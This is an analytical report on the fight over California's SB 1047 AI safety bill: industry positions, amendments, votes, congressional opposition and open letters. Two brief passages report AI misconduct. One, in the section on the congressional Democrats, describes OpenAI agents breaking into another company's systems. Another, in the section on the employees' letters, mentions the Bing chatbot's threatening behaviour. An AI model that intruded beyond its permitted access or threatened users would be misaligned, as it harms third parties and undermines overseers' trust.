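OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, sent the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. OpenAI (2024) argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that states lack the experts to handle them, unlike the federal government. It warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers would leave California. OpenAI also emailed the letter to the press and copied it to Newsom and the members of the Assembly, a week before the Assembly voted.

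Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", as PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported. He slightly overstated this, since OpenAI did mention the safety protocols, the Attorney General's powers and the Board of Frontier Models. But it proposed no change to any of them, even though it thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussions. Its objection was that the federal government should handle these matters, which no amendment to the bill could have answered.

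Anthropic also thought that federal regulation might be better in theory, but the two companies disagreed about whether it would come in time. Anthropic expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years and didn't believe Congress would act by then. OpenAI was encouraged by President Biden's executive order on AI and by bills in Congress, and named three that it supported. OpenAI described them as backing a federal AI safety institute, shared research computing and AI education. None of that would require developers to adopt a safety plan, so OpenAI's letter gave little reason to expect Congress to match SB 1047 soon.

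Google and Meta had opposed the bill before the August amendments. Google told lawmakers that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta wrote that it would deter innovation, according to Local News Matters. Kevin McKinley, who managed state policy for Meta, was more conciliatory when he met the Los Angeles Times editorial board in early August. He said Meta agreed with the goals Wiener described but worried about open-source development, and he called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix". Meta declined to discuss the amendments when they came out a week later. Microsoft, which ran one of the largest cloud businesses, would have had to check its customers' identities under the bill, but the news coverage that quotes Google and Meta cites no letter from Microsoft and so doesn't show whether it supported or opposed the bill.

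The business coalition led by CalChamber conceded that the amendments "touched on" perjury and the timing of tests, but said that no amount of clarification could fix the bill. Its first specific objection concerned liability. It compared a model to an engine, arguing that the law would not hold an engine's designer automatically liable just because somebody later put the engine into a dangerous car.

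Anthropic had already rejected a similar comparison. It wrote in July that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would rightly not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent this. But a developer can, at least in principle, train an AI model to refuse such requests, so Anthropic thought developers should have some duty to try. This argument seems right for a model that the developer runs on its own servers. It is less convincing for an open model, because users can train the refusals away, which may partly explain why Meta and Anthropic saw the bill so differently.

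Under the amended text, a developer who had taken reasonable care would have complied with the bill even if someone later misused the model, so "automatically liable" was a poor description. The coalition asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if some risk remained. By Calvin's definition it could, since the standard was what a reasonable person would do, and reasonable people accept some risks. But nobody knew how a court would apply that standard to a case involving a biological weapon, and a cautious company might have decided not to release a model because of that uncertainty.

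The coalition's objection to identity checks was stronger. Cloud companies would have had to collect customers' personal details and predict whether they meant to use a covered model. Anthropic had also wanted these rules removed, because it thought they duplicated federal ones.

On 26 August Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains the Grok models, unexpectedly supported the bill. He wrote on X that the decision was "a tough call" and would upset some people, but that California should "probably" pass the bill (Fortune, 2024). He cited the risk to the public and his 20 years of arguing for AI regulation. In 2023 he had also signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. Nothing in his post suggests that the amendments reassured him, though they may have.

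| Actor | Before the August amendments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not support the bill; promised support if Wiener made all its changes | Benefits "likely" outweigh costs; no endorsement |
| OpenAI | In talks with Wiener's staff | Opposed |
| Google | Opposed | No announced change |
| Meta | Opposed, mainly over open-source models | Declined to discuss the amendments |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear |
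| Elon Musk (xAI) | In favour of AI regulation in general | Supported the bill |
| CalChamber's coalition | Opposed | Opposed |

### Did Wiener give away too much?

The Los Angeles Times reported that some people, whom it didn't name, believed the amendments weakened the bill. For advocates of a strict law, the most serious problem was the loss of penalties before harm. SB 1047 was meant to prevent disasters, but under the amended bill a company that ignored its duties and happened to cause no harm would have paid nothing. The threat of paying afterwards may also be weak in the cases the bill was about, since a catastrophe could cost far more than a company is worth. Published safety protocols, binding rules for auditors and injunctions made up for some of this, but it's hard to say how much.

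The bill's sponsors defended the changes. After the Assembly vote, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called it a landmark for AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton praised the bill and asked for "legislation with real teeth". Both statements appear in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. They wanted Newsom's signature, so they had little reason to express any disappointment then.

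Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and that Wiener had appeased a couple of leading companies while neglecting universities and open-source developers. Anthropic did get more than anyone else. But the shutdown definition and the $10 million threshold were substantive changes for people who modify open models, and Wiener had also moved CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, into the University of California system, partly to serve academic researchers.

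### The final votes and what the concessions bought

The Appropriations Committee released the bill by 11 votes to 3. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day, 30–9. (Wiener's office announced slightly different numbers for both floor votes, 49–15 and 29–9.)

Seven of the 16 Assembly members who voted no were Democrats, among them Jacqui Irwin and Evan Low, who represented part of Silicon Valley. Only two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes. Wiener's office celebrated the vote as "bipartisan," but the no votes were more evenly split between the parties than the yes votes. Roll calls in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) show that 13 of the 15 members who did not vote on the bill voted on the next one that afternoon, so most of them were probably avoiding a choice rather than absent.

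If Wiener made the amendments to win companies' support, they gained him little. Anthropic is the only company whose change of position clearly followed from them. It had promised full support if all of its proposed changes were adopted. About half were, and it gave the bill partial support without endorsing it. That refusal looks rather ungenerous, since Fortune (2024) described the company as heavily involved in keeping burdensome obligations out of the final version. But Anthropic had said in July that it might respond this way, so Wiener knew that partial changes might not win its endorsement.

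Perhaps the concessions were meant for legislators. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, thought that some of them made passage more likely, and Wicks said after the committee's vote that many members wanted rules that would not stifle innovation. The vote counts show no gain. The bill had passed the Assembly Judiciary Committee 9–1 before the August amendments, and its margin in the Senate shrank between May and August. But opposition was growing all summer, and the unamended bill might have done worse. SB 1047 passed the Assembly with 48 votes, seven more than it needed, so the amendments saved it if at least eight of those supporters would have withheld their votes from the July text. That seems plausible, given how many Democrats withheld their votes from even the lighter version, but no one has shown it.

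The amendments seem to have only partly satisfied members of Congress who already opposed the bill. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, thanking the Assembly for improving the text but saying that "substantial problems" remained. Rivas still voted for the bill.

A third possibility is that the opponents would have fought any state law on frontier AI, whatever its wording. The clearest evidence for this is OpenAI's letter, in which the company accepted state laws on deepfakes and bias in hiring but wanted frontier models left to the federal government. But if that had been a firm principle, OpenAI should have opposed SB 53 a year later, and it didn't. Either its position had softened by then or the contents of SB 1047 had mattered more to it than the letter suggested.

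The California Chamber of Commerce fits the description better, since it opposed both bills. In its September 2024 request for a veto, it told Newsom that there had been "no fixing this bill" however often Wiener amended it (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024). But it also objected to "untenable liability risks", and Wiener had never offered to remove liability for harm. The 2024 amendments therefore don't show whether a bill without that liability could have won the industry over.

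## The congressional Democrats who opposed SB 1047

In August 2024, before the Assembly voted on SB 1047, nine California Democrats in Congress publicly opposed it. Eight of them asked Governor Newsom, a fellow Democrat, to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issued her own statement. Members of Congress usually leave state bills to state legislators, but these members opposed a bill by a Democratic state senator while a Democratic legislature was still working on it.

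The eight called their own step "somewhat unusual", and Wiener told The New Republic in *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) that members of Congress had never lobbied against any of his other bills. According to The American Prospect, Pelosi had apparently never opposed a state bill by a fellow Democrat in her decades in Congress. California's members more often defend the state's laws against Washington, as some of these nine had done for its privacy and clean air rules.

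### Two letters and a statement

Zoe Lofgren represented San José and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that she rarely contacted the legislature about its bills but had not expected this one to move so quickly. She argued that SB 1047 dealt with hypothetical dangers, relied on safety standards that did not exist yet and would discourage companies from releasing open models. She supported the whistleblower protections and the CalCompute cluster but urged the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

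Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He found the remark about speed puzzling, since he had published his outline almost a year earlier and the bill had already passed five committees and the Senate. He also wrote that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns. If so, Lofgren opposed the bill in writing without first trying to change it through private talks with him.

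Business groups publicised the letter within two days. CalChamber (2024) reported it to its members on 9 August, and the same day the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) praised Lofgren and joined the opposition.

The letter to Newsom followed on 15 August. Lofgren organised it and signed it with Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They repeated much of her case and told the governor that the bill would create risks for the state's economy "with very little public safety benefit", as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). They wrote the letter before the Appropriations Committee released the amended bill that day. Lofgren and Eshoo addressed the new version four days later in their letter to the Assembly's speaker, which is the better guide to what the amendments left unresolved.

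In a statement on 16 August, Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to the copy kept by Longterm Wiki. She relied mostly on other people's judgement, citing Lofgren, the letter to Newsom and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had attacked the bill in *Fortune* ten days earlier. She also pointed to a bipartisan House task force on AI. In a response reported by The Voice of San Francisco, Wiener again pointed to the large labs' own promises to do safety testing.

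### The arguments and the amended bill

**Speculative risks.** Lofgren and her colleagues said that SB 1047 concentrated on extreme scenarios and ignored harms people were already suffering, such as deepfakes, discrimination and misinformation. The complaint about ignored harms was weak because, as Wiener explained, the California legislature usually deals with one problem per bill, and he listed nine other AI bills on these subjects. About 30 AI bills were still moving through the legislature, and Newsom signed 17 that year, according to a lawyer quoted by Roll Call. Wiener later called the argument "bad-faith whataboutism", but bad faith is harder to show. Khanna, for one, said he had been pushing for rules on deepfakes, misinformation and the protection of workers (SiliconANGLE (2024)).

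The members had a better point about evidence. Lofgren wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, and nobody had shown such a case. Wiener replied that the bill addressed tangible threats such as engineered pathogens and attacks on the electricity grid, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had identified weapons of mass destruction as a potential risk of their own models. Because the bill covered only models more expensive than any known at the time, the safety record of existing models could not show whether the next ones would be safe or dangerous. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether a state should act before it has evidence of harm.

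**Immature standards.** Lofgren claimed that the bill would make companies follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had not yet written. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi replied for the sponsor Encode Justice that the bill contained no such requirement and that NIST had published guidance in July. Wiener described this guidance more accurately as a detailed draft. He added that lawmakers would never pass anything if they waited for completely clear standards.

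The August amendments partly met Lofgren's concern, because the reasonable care standard let developers comply without a test that proved a model safe. Lofgren and Eshoo still wrote in their later letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats, that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and that researchers disagreed even about definitions. This was probably their strongest argument, but it supports a flexible law at least as well as no law, and the amendments had made the bill more flexible.

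The eight had also predicted that the bill's computing thresholds would "almost certainly be obsolete" by the time it took effect, according to a news report reposted by iSideWith. This criticism was half right, since the state could update the main computing threshold but not the cost threshold.

Lofgren wrote that the "kill switch" would destroy the businesses that grow up around AI models, because no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could turn off. This was wrong for open models even before August, as Wiener pointed out, because the shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled. Developers that run models on their own servers can already cut off access, so the bill would have added little risk for businesses that build on those models.

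Her objection to liability was stronger. She expected developers to stop releasing open models if they were responsible for what others did with them. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, made the same point to Roll Call and compared such liability to banning raw materials because somebody might make something dangerous from them. The August limits on liability helped, but the original developer could still be responsible after someone else made a cheap modification, so the worry remained reasonable for the few companies that might release an open model costing over $100 million.

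Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that the law would achieve little, since someone could release a dangerous modified model in another state and Californians could download it. Wiener had already noted that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. The bill would have covered a company like Meta, but not a developer with no business in the state.

**Companies leaving California.** The eight Democrats warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from the state, in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted a company from the bill, for the same reason. Withholding models was more plausible. Lofgren noted that Meta had just decided not to release some of its models in Europe because of the rules there, and the European Union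 is a larger market than California. Wiener answered that similar predictions about the state's privacy law had been wrong. Gandhi doubted that any large company would give up the world's fifth-largest economy over a modest burden.

Lofgren and Eshoo thought Congress should regulate frontier models because AI affects the whole country and only the federal government can negotiate international rules. For biological and nuclear weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. Such controls might work well against those weapons but would do nothing about cyberattacks, which SB 1047 also covered.

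Wiener again pointed to Congress's inaction on technology. Gandhi added that Congress could override a state law whenever it passed its own, so SB 1047 would not have stopped the members from writing a better one. That is a good answer to the claim that Washington should have the final say, but it doesn't address the claim that the bill would do damage in the meantime.

### How the intervention may have worked

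The letters and Pelosi's statement were mostly outside pressure, because the members made their case in public. They may also have spoken to Newsom privately, but the published letters can't show that.

The members may have given Newsom political cover. A governor who vetoes an AI safety bill can easily look as if he is doing the technology industry a favour, but the veto is easier to defend when eight members of his own party have requested it, led by the senior Democrat on the responsible committee. Opponents saw the value of this, and an industry coalition cited the members' letter in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren praised him and said that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024)).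 Newsom gave a similar reason for the veto.

Political cover makes a veto easier to defend, but Newsom may have wanted to veto the bill anyway. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) quotes Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, as saying that he was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, especially from an industry that drives the swings in the state's income tax revenue. On her account, that opposition was enough reason for a veto, even without pressure from Congress.

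The members may also have wanted to show other Democrats that opposing the bill was acceptable. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener, also publicly asked for more work on it. If the members were trying to influence the legislature, they mostly failed, since most Assembly Democrats voted for the bill. Their opposition may have made it easier for others to withhold their votes, but the industry campaign was under way at the same time.

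Supporters of the bill said the members were repeating what industry lobbyists had told them. Gandhi wrote that their arguments echoed industry talking points, "intentional or unintentional". A San Francisco Chronicle report, carried by Government Technology as *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, also noted that the arguments resembled those of Meta and venture capitalists. A commentary in The Guardian says that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz was the first to publish the letter to Newsom. If that is right, somebody gave the firm an early copy, which suggests coordination over publicity but doesn't show who wrote the letter.

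Similar wording is weak evidence of who influenced whom, because business groups and members of Congress could have copied each other. The L.A. Area Chamber objected that the bill made firms follow NIST guidance "which does not yet exist" and neglected problems like misinformation. Lofgren had used nearly the same words two days earlier, so the Chamber was apparently copying her.

Lofgren and Eshoo said that in reaching their position they had relied heavily on the Science Committee's Democratic staff, including scientists and engineers. They also said that the committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus. The staff had also written a memo on the amended bill. Lofgren and Eshoo said openly that these staff members talked to industry and venture capitalists, along with academics and civil society groups. Industry arguments could easily have reached them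 through the staff without anyone telling them what to write in a letter.

The two also departed from the industry's position. They supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and they praised the new public reporting requirements for making frontier AI more transparent. Their support suggests that at least these two opponents objected to particular parts of SB 1047 and not to every state rule on frontier AI. SB 53 later included versions of all three provisions, though this doesn't mean Wiener took them from the letter, since they were already in SB 1047.

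### Donations, family ties and motives

In The American Prospect, journalist Garrison Lovely examined the 20 largest career contributors to each of Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. He found $2.7 million from leading AI companies and investors, plus $1.5 million from software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill. Together, these made up nearly half of what those top contributors gave. Google was the largest source, at almost $1 million. Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team.

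These ties are hard to interpret because the totals include gifts from employees, and all three members represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many of their constituents worked for these companies. Employees don't always share their employer's views. Mission Local reported that when Wiener ran for Congress in 2026, he benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from people working at OpenAI and Anthropic. The donations are a reason to check the members' arguments carefully, but they can't show why the members made them.

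Pelosi had a financial interest too. Her household held between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to her 2023 disclosure. In June and July 2024 her husband bought Nvidia shares worth an estimated $2.4 million. Nobody has produced evidence that this influenced her statement. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* says that Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor and AI investor close to both Pelosi and Newsom, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. If he did, his inside pressure might help explain both her statement and the veto, in which case her statement influenced the veto less than the order of events suggests.

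Fei-Fei Li, the expert Pelosi recommended, had a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. That interest is relevant when reading her essay, though researchers without such backing could share her concern about academic access to open models.

Politico reported a claim that Pelosi had an electoral motive for opposing the bill, since Wiener was expected to run for her seat when she retired, possibly against her daughter Christine. Pelosi rejected the claim in an interview reported in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024), saying that her position had "nothing to do with elections" and that she didn't want California to go down a bad path. The claim would not explain why the other eight Democrats opposed the bill, and Lofgren had opposed it nine days before Pelosi did. According to Citation Needed, Wiener won Pelosi's seat in November 2026,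 defeating San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan.

### What the members did afterwards

After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Pelosi and members who had requested the veto to take the lead in Congress. In its letter, which MacKenzie describes in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, the group reminded them that they had supported the bill's whistleblower protections and asked them to pass such protections nationally.

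Most of the delegation seems to have stayed out of the debate over SB 53. After the bill became law, Wiener told The New Republic that the 2024 letter was the only time members of Congress had lobbied against one of his bills, so by his account none lobbied against SB 53. Eshoo and Cárdenas had left Congress by then. The others may have found the lighter bill acceptable. It had also become awkward for a Democrat to argue that California should defer to Washington, where Republicans were trying to block state AI laws without replacing them.

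Mission Local asked the eight signers about their letter in 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Most declined to comment or didn't respond. Lofgren and Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna thought, as he had in 2024, that federal regulation was better. He said he had been calling for an AI safety institute with power over reinforcement learning, the reward-based training method he blamed for the incident. But the case for leaving the matter to Congress had depended on Congress acting, and by 2026 the country still had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

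## Open letters from scientists, lab employees and actors

Between 6 August and 24 September 2024, scientists, employees of AI companies, actors and unions published letters and articles for and against SB 1047, most of them addressed to Newsom. Wiener's office and one of the bill's sponsors helped organise some of this outside pressure.

### Scientists for and against the bill

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist whom Pelosi later cited, published *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024) in *Fortune* on 6 August. She argued that developers cannot predict every use of a model and that liability would make them too cautious. She expected the bill's "kill switch" to scare programmers away from open models, which students and academic researchers depend on. She wrote for the general public, but ended by offering to help Wiener write a different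 bill.

Li's warning that programmers could lose a model they had downloaded did not match the bill, which by then required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. Her concern about research was more plausible. Universities mostly study large models that companies release, so they would have less to study if a company like Meta kept its best model closed for fear of liability. Li acknowledged that no academic model reached the bill's threshold, but thought this could change if governments spent more on public research.

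CalChamber quoted the article at length three days later, under a headline that listed "Tech Experts" among the bill's opponents. CalChamber also reported a statement against the bill by researchers at seven University of California campuses, joined by postdocs and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. They called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". They also said that its exemptions for open models were insufficient and that nobody had a scientific way to forecast AI risks or assess dangerous capabilities.

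The best-known letter in favour of the bill is dated 7 August. Its signatories were Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a standard AI textbook. They addressed it to Newsom and the leaders of both houses, and gave it first to TIME. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill the "bare minimum". They noted that it required no licence, let companies assess their own risks and did not impose strict liability (liability regardless of fault). They thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years rather than decades.

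The four also warned that removing the bill's basic measures would be a "historic mistake". Eight days later Wiener accepted amendments that removed most penalties that could apply before harm occurred. At least two of the four still supported the bill in September. Hinton signed the employees' statement, and Lessig joined a group of academics who called the bill a "solid step forward", according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

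One of their arguments was weak. They wrote that if the risks were science fiction, companies should have no problem being held accountable for them. But a company that thinks the risks are imaginary would still have to pay for tests, auditors and lawyers, and might reasonably object to the expense.

Some organisations wanted changes to the bill without calling for its defeat. On 8 August, Mozilla (2024) wrote to Wiener with Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and EleutherAI, a research group that builds them. They supported the goal of responsible development and thanked his staff for listening, but thought the bill as written would harm open-source developers.

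Bengio replied to Li in *Fortune* on the morning of 15 August, the day the Appropriations Committee released the bill. His article, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), argued that turning voluntary commitments into legal ones would stop careless companies from gaining an advantage over careful ones. He also wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework", although the bill he praised relied on their own risk assessments. The bill's audits would have reduced this problem without removing it. According to a note below the article, Wiener's office helped get it published, so the bill's author was helping to create public pressure on the governor and on his fellow legislators.

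### What the experts disagreed about

Both sides accepted some regulation but disagreed about what a law could sensibly require. Li wrote that she was "not anti-AI governance", and Bengio said he would have preferred strong federal rules.

The most important scientific disagreement was over testing. The university researchers thought that assessments of dangerous capabilities were not scientific enough to base a law on. Bengio and colleagues accepted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but considered them "probable and significant enough" to justify tests and precautions. A test can show that a model gives real help with a weapon even if nobody can forecast what next year's models will do, but a test that finds nothing is much less informative because the testers may have missed something. I think this favours requiring tests while being modest about what a good result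 proves.

They also disagreed about whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued publicly that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. NetChoice and its allies similarly wrote to Newsom that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Regulating uses works well for a hiring tool, for example, because the state can identify and regulate the employer using it, but it works badly for terrorism. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, asked whether al-Qaeda would comply with California regulations. If the user ignores the law, the developer may be the only party a safety rule can influence in advance.

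LeCun's opposition was awkward for supporters because he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Bengio and Hinton. He had also long dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as premature. (One news article listed him among the bill's supporters, apparently by mistake.)

Critics worried that developers of open models would be held responsible for things they could not control. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, said that open-source developers cannot track changes to their code or make sure that an "off switch" works. The off-switch objection was out of date by then, but the inability to track changes still mattered for liability. Bengio saw the same lack of control as a reason to be careful before releasing much more capable models. He mentioned an open model that people were using on a massive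 scale to generate child pornography, against its developer's terms of use, and noted that nobody could take the model back.

Some critics also suspected that regulation would protect the largest developers from competition, a worry Fortune (2024) described in July. This suspicion is hard to reconcile with the opposition of Google, Meta and OpenAI, three of the companies that were supposed to benefit. Anthropic's influence on the amendments made the suspicion more plausible, but several of the changes it won also helped smaller developers.

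Both sides questioned their opponents' motives. Supporters brought up the funding of Li's startup, while opponents attacked Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety for owning equity in an AI company. Hendrycks responded by giving away about $20 million of that equity, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill. LeCun worked for a company that opposed the bill, but he had expressed similar views in many other debates.

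A less demanding bill, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, attracted broader support in 2025. It would have set up voluntary testing of AI systems. In a letter supporting it, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Lessig and others called it the best-designed model yet. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that milder proposals like this were winning over opponents of SB 1047. This suggests that some critics had objected more to mandatory duties and liability than to the idea of a state law on AI safety.

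### Employees who disagreed with their employers

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, wrote to Newsom and the legislative leaders on 23 August, two days after OpenAI came out against SB 1047. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they said they had joined the company to make its systems safe and left because they no longer trusted it to do so.

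They accused OpenAI of deploying GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures and of firing a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They also objected that the federal bills OpenAI preferred would not protect whistleblowers. They compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes, though they disagreed with some of them.

On 9 September a much larger group of current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a statement asking Newsom to sign the bill. Axios counted around 120 signers. They included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, and xAI's head of legal. The signers wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons and cyberattacks more accessible, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies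 to test for such dangers.

The statement's signers took very different risks. Leike and Saunders had already left OpenAI, and xAI's lawyer was supporting a bill that his boss, Elon Musk, had endorsed two weeks earlier. But 37 of the signers worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*. Some people signed anonymously, which suggests they expected trouble at work.

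The signers had reasons to worry. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that when they resigned, OpenAI had demanded that they give up the right ever to criticise it or risk losing equity worth millions of dollars. Current employees could also fear losing a promotion or their job, or seeing any shares they held fall in value if the bill hurt the company. Even if SB 1047's whistleblower protections had been in force, they would not have helped the signers, because they covered reports to public officials and not open letters.

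People who take such risks are probably sincere, but they can still be wrong. The signers were also a small, self-selected part of the companies' staff, and some of the best known had worked on safety, which attracts people already worried about AI. Their statement shows that some insiders supported the bill, but not that most did.

The signers came from the companies that would have to run the bill's tests, and their most useful contribution was to say that the tests could be done. CalChamber had called the bill's requirements impractical and at times infeasible, and university researchers had doubted the tests. However, the statement gave little evidence beyond the signers' word and revealed no internal test results. The letter by Saunders and Kokotajlo gave officials more to investigate, although some of it, such as the threatening behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, was already famous.

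Both letters were outside pressure from people with inside knowledge. An employee who knows about a danger can tell managers, who may ignore it, or tell the public, which may get the employee fired and reveal trade secrets. Whistleblower protection adds a third option, a private report to the state, which gives officials information that would otherwise stay in the company. Employees who campaign publicly for this protection can in that sense connect outside and inside pressure.

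The Assembly privacy committee seems to have taken this idea seriously in June, after the earlier employees' letter, but the two later letters came too late to change the text of SB 1047. SB 53 kept protections for employees who report critical risks. After SB 53 lost its audit requirement, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said that catching violations would depend almost entirely on company insiders speaking up.

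### Actors, unions and women's groups

In the second week of September, SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and other performers, asked Newsom to sign the bill. So did the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published all three letters. SAG-AFTRA mentioned deepfake pornography and the theft of performers' likenesses, problems that SB 1047 did not address, and called the bill "a measured first step". The two women's groups based their appeals on warnings by AI experts. Christian Nunes, the president of the National Organization for Women, reminded Newsom that women had repeatedly voted for him.

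ParentsTogether Action (2024), an advocacy group for families, wrote to Newsom on 17 September and compared AI to social media, where parents had been "playing catch up". Two days later NAVA (2024), an association of voice actors, and other organisations asked him to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on disclosing the data used to train AI. The supporters' coalition also included the Service Employees International Union, with nearly two million members, and the California Federation of Labor Unions. Opponents were also collecting signatures for an open letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, which warned Newsom of unintended consequences.

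More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures published their letter on 24 September, with the decision due by the end of the month. The signers included Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes and SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher. They added no technical evidence. Deadline quotes them as saying the bill would implement the safeguards "these industry insiders are asking for", a reference to the employees' statement two weeks earlier.

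The Hollywood signatories had a political relationship with Newsom. "We voted for you," they wrote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reported that several had supported him in the 2021 recall election and that J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign.

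Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, thought this support had little to do with catastrophic risk. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quoted, he wrote that the sponsor Encode Justice had recruited over a hundred SAG-AFTRA members who simply disliked AI, and that some of them dismissed the danger the bill was about. There is some evidence for this. In a video backing the bill, the comedian Adam Conover called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing", though he also said the industry was causing real risks. The sponsors offered talking points and draft scripts to anyone willing to record such a video.

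Hollywood's support for SB 1047 may have been genuine even though it was organised. A person in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signers had written the Hollywood letter and that many had read the whole bill. The signers wrote that the bill was about protecting everyone, not just artists. SB 1047 was the first AI bill SAG-AFTRA had supported that did not directly concern its own industry.

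A week before the Hollywood letter, Newsom had signed two bills in which SAG-AFTRA had a more direct interest. One protects performers in contracts over their digital likenesses, and the other, according to Fortune (2024), stops companies from commercially using replicas of dead performers without their estates' consent. Signing them may have made it easier for him to disappoint the union on SB 1047. The celebrities' contact said some of them felt "played" and suspected the signings were a deliberate distraction, while others still trusted him. No evidence of his intentions has come out, and he could have signed the two bills because he supported them.

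### What effect the letters had

| Letter or article | Addressed to | Days before the veto | Visible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 6 August | The public | 54 | CalChamber, Pelosi and other members of Congress cited it |
| Bengio and colleagues, 7 August | Newsom and legislative leaders | 53 | The legislature passed the bill, after loosening it |
| Mozilla and others, 8 August | Wiener | 52 | Possibly the August limits on liability for modified models |
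| Saunders and Kokotajlo, 23 August | Newsom and legislative leaders | 37 | None known from Newsom |
| AI company employees, 9 September | Newsom | 20 | The Hollywood signers cited it |
| SAG-AFTRA and women's groups, second week of September | Newsom | 16–20 | His office said it would judge the bill "on its merits" |
| Hollywood figures, 24 September | Newsom | 5 | The same answer |

By early August, the supporters' letters had refuted the claim that AI experts were united against SB 1047. Wiener used this in his response to Pelosi, pointing to the pioneers of machine learning who backed the bill. The letters also gave legislators and unions without technical expertise somebody to rely on. It is unknown whether the letters won any votes in the Assembly.

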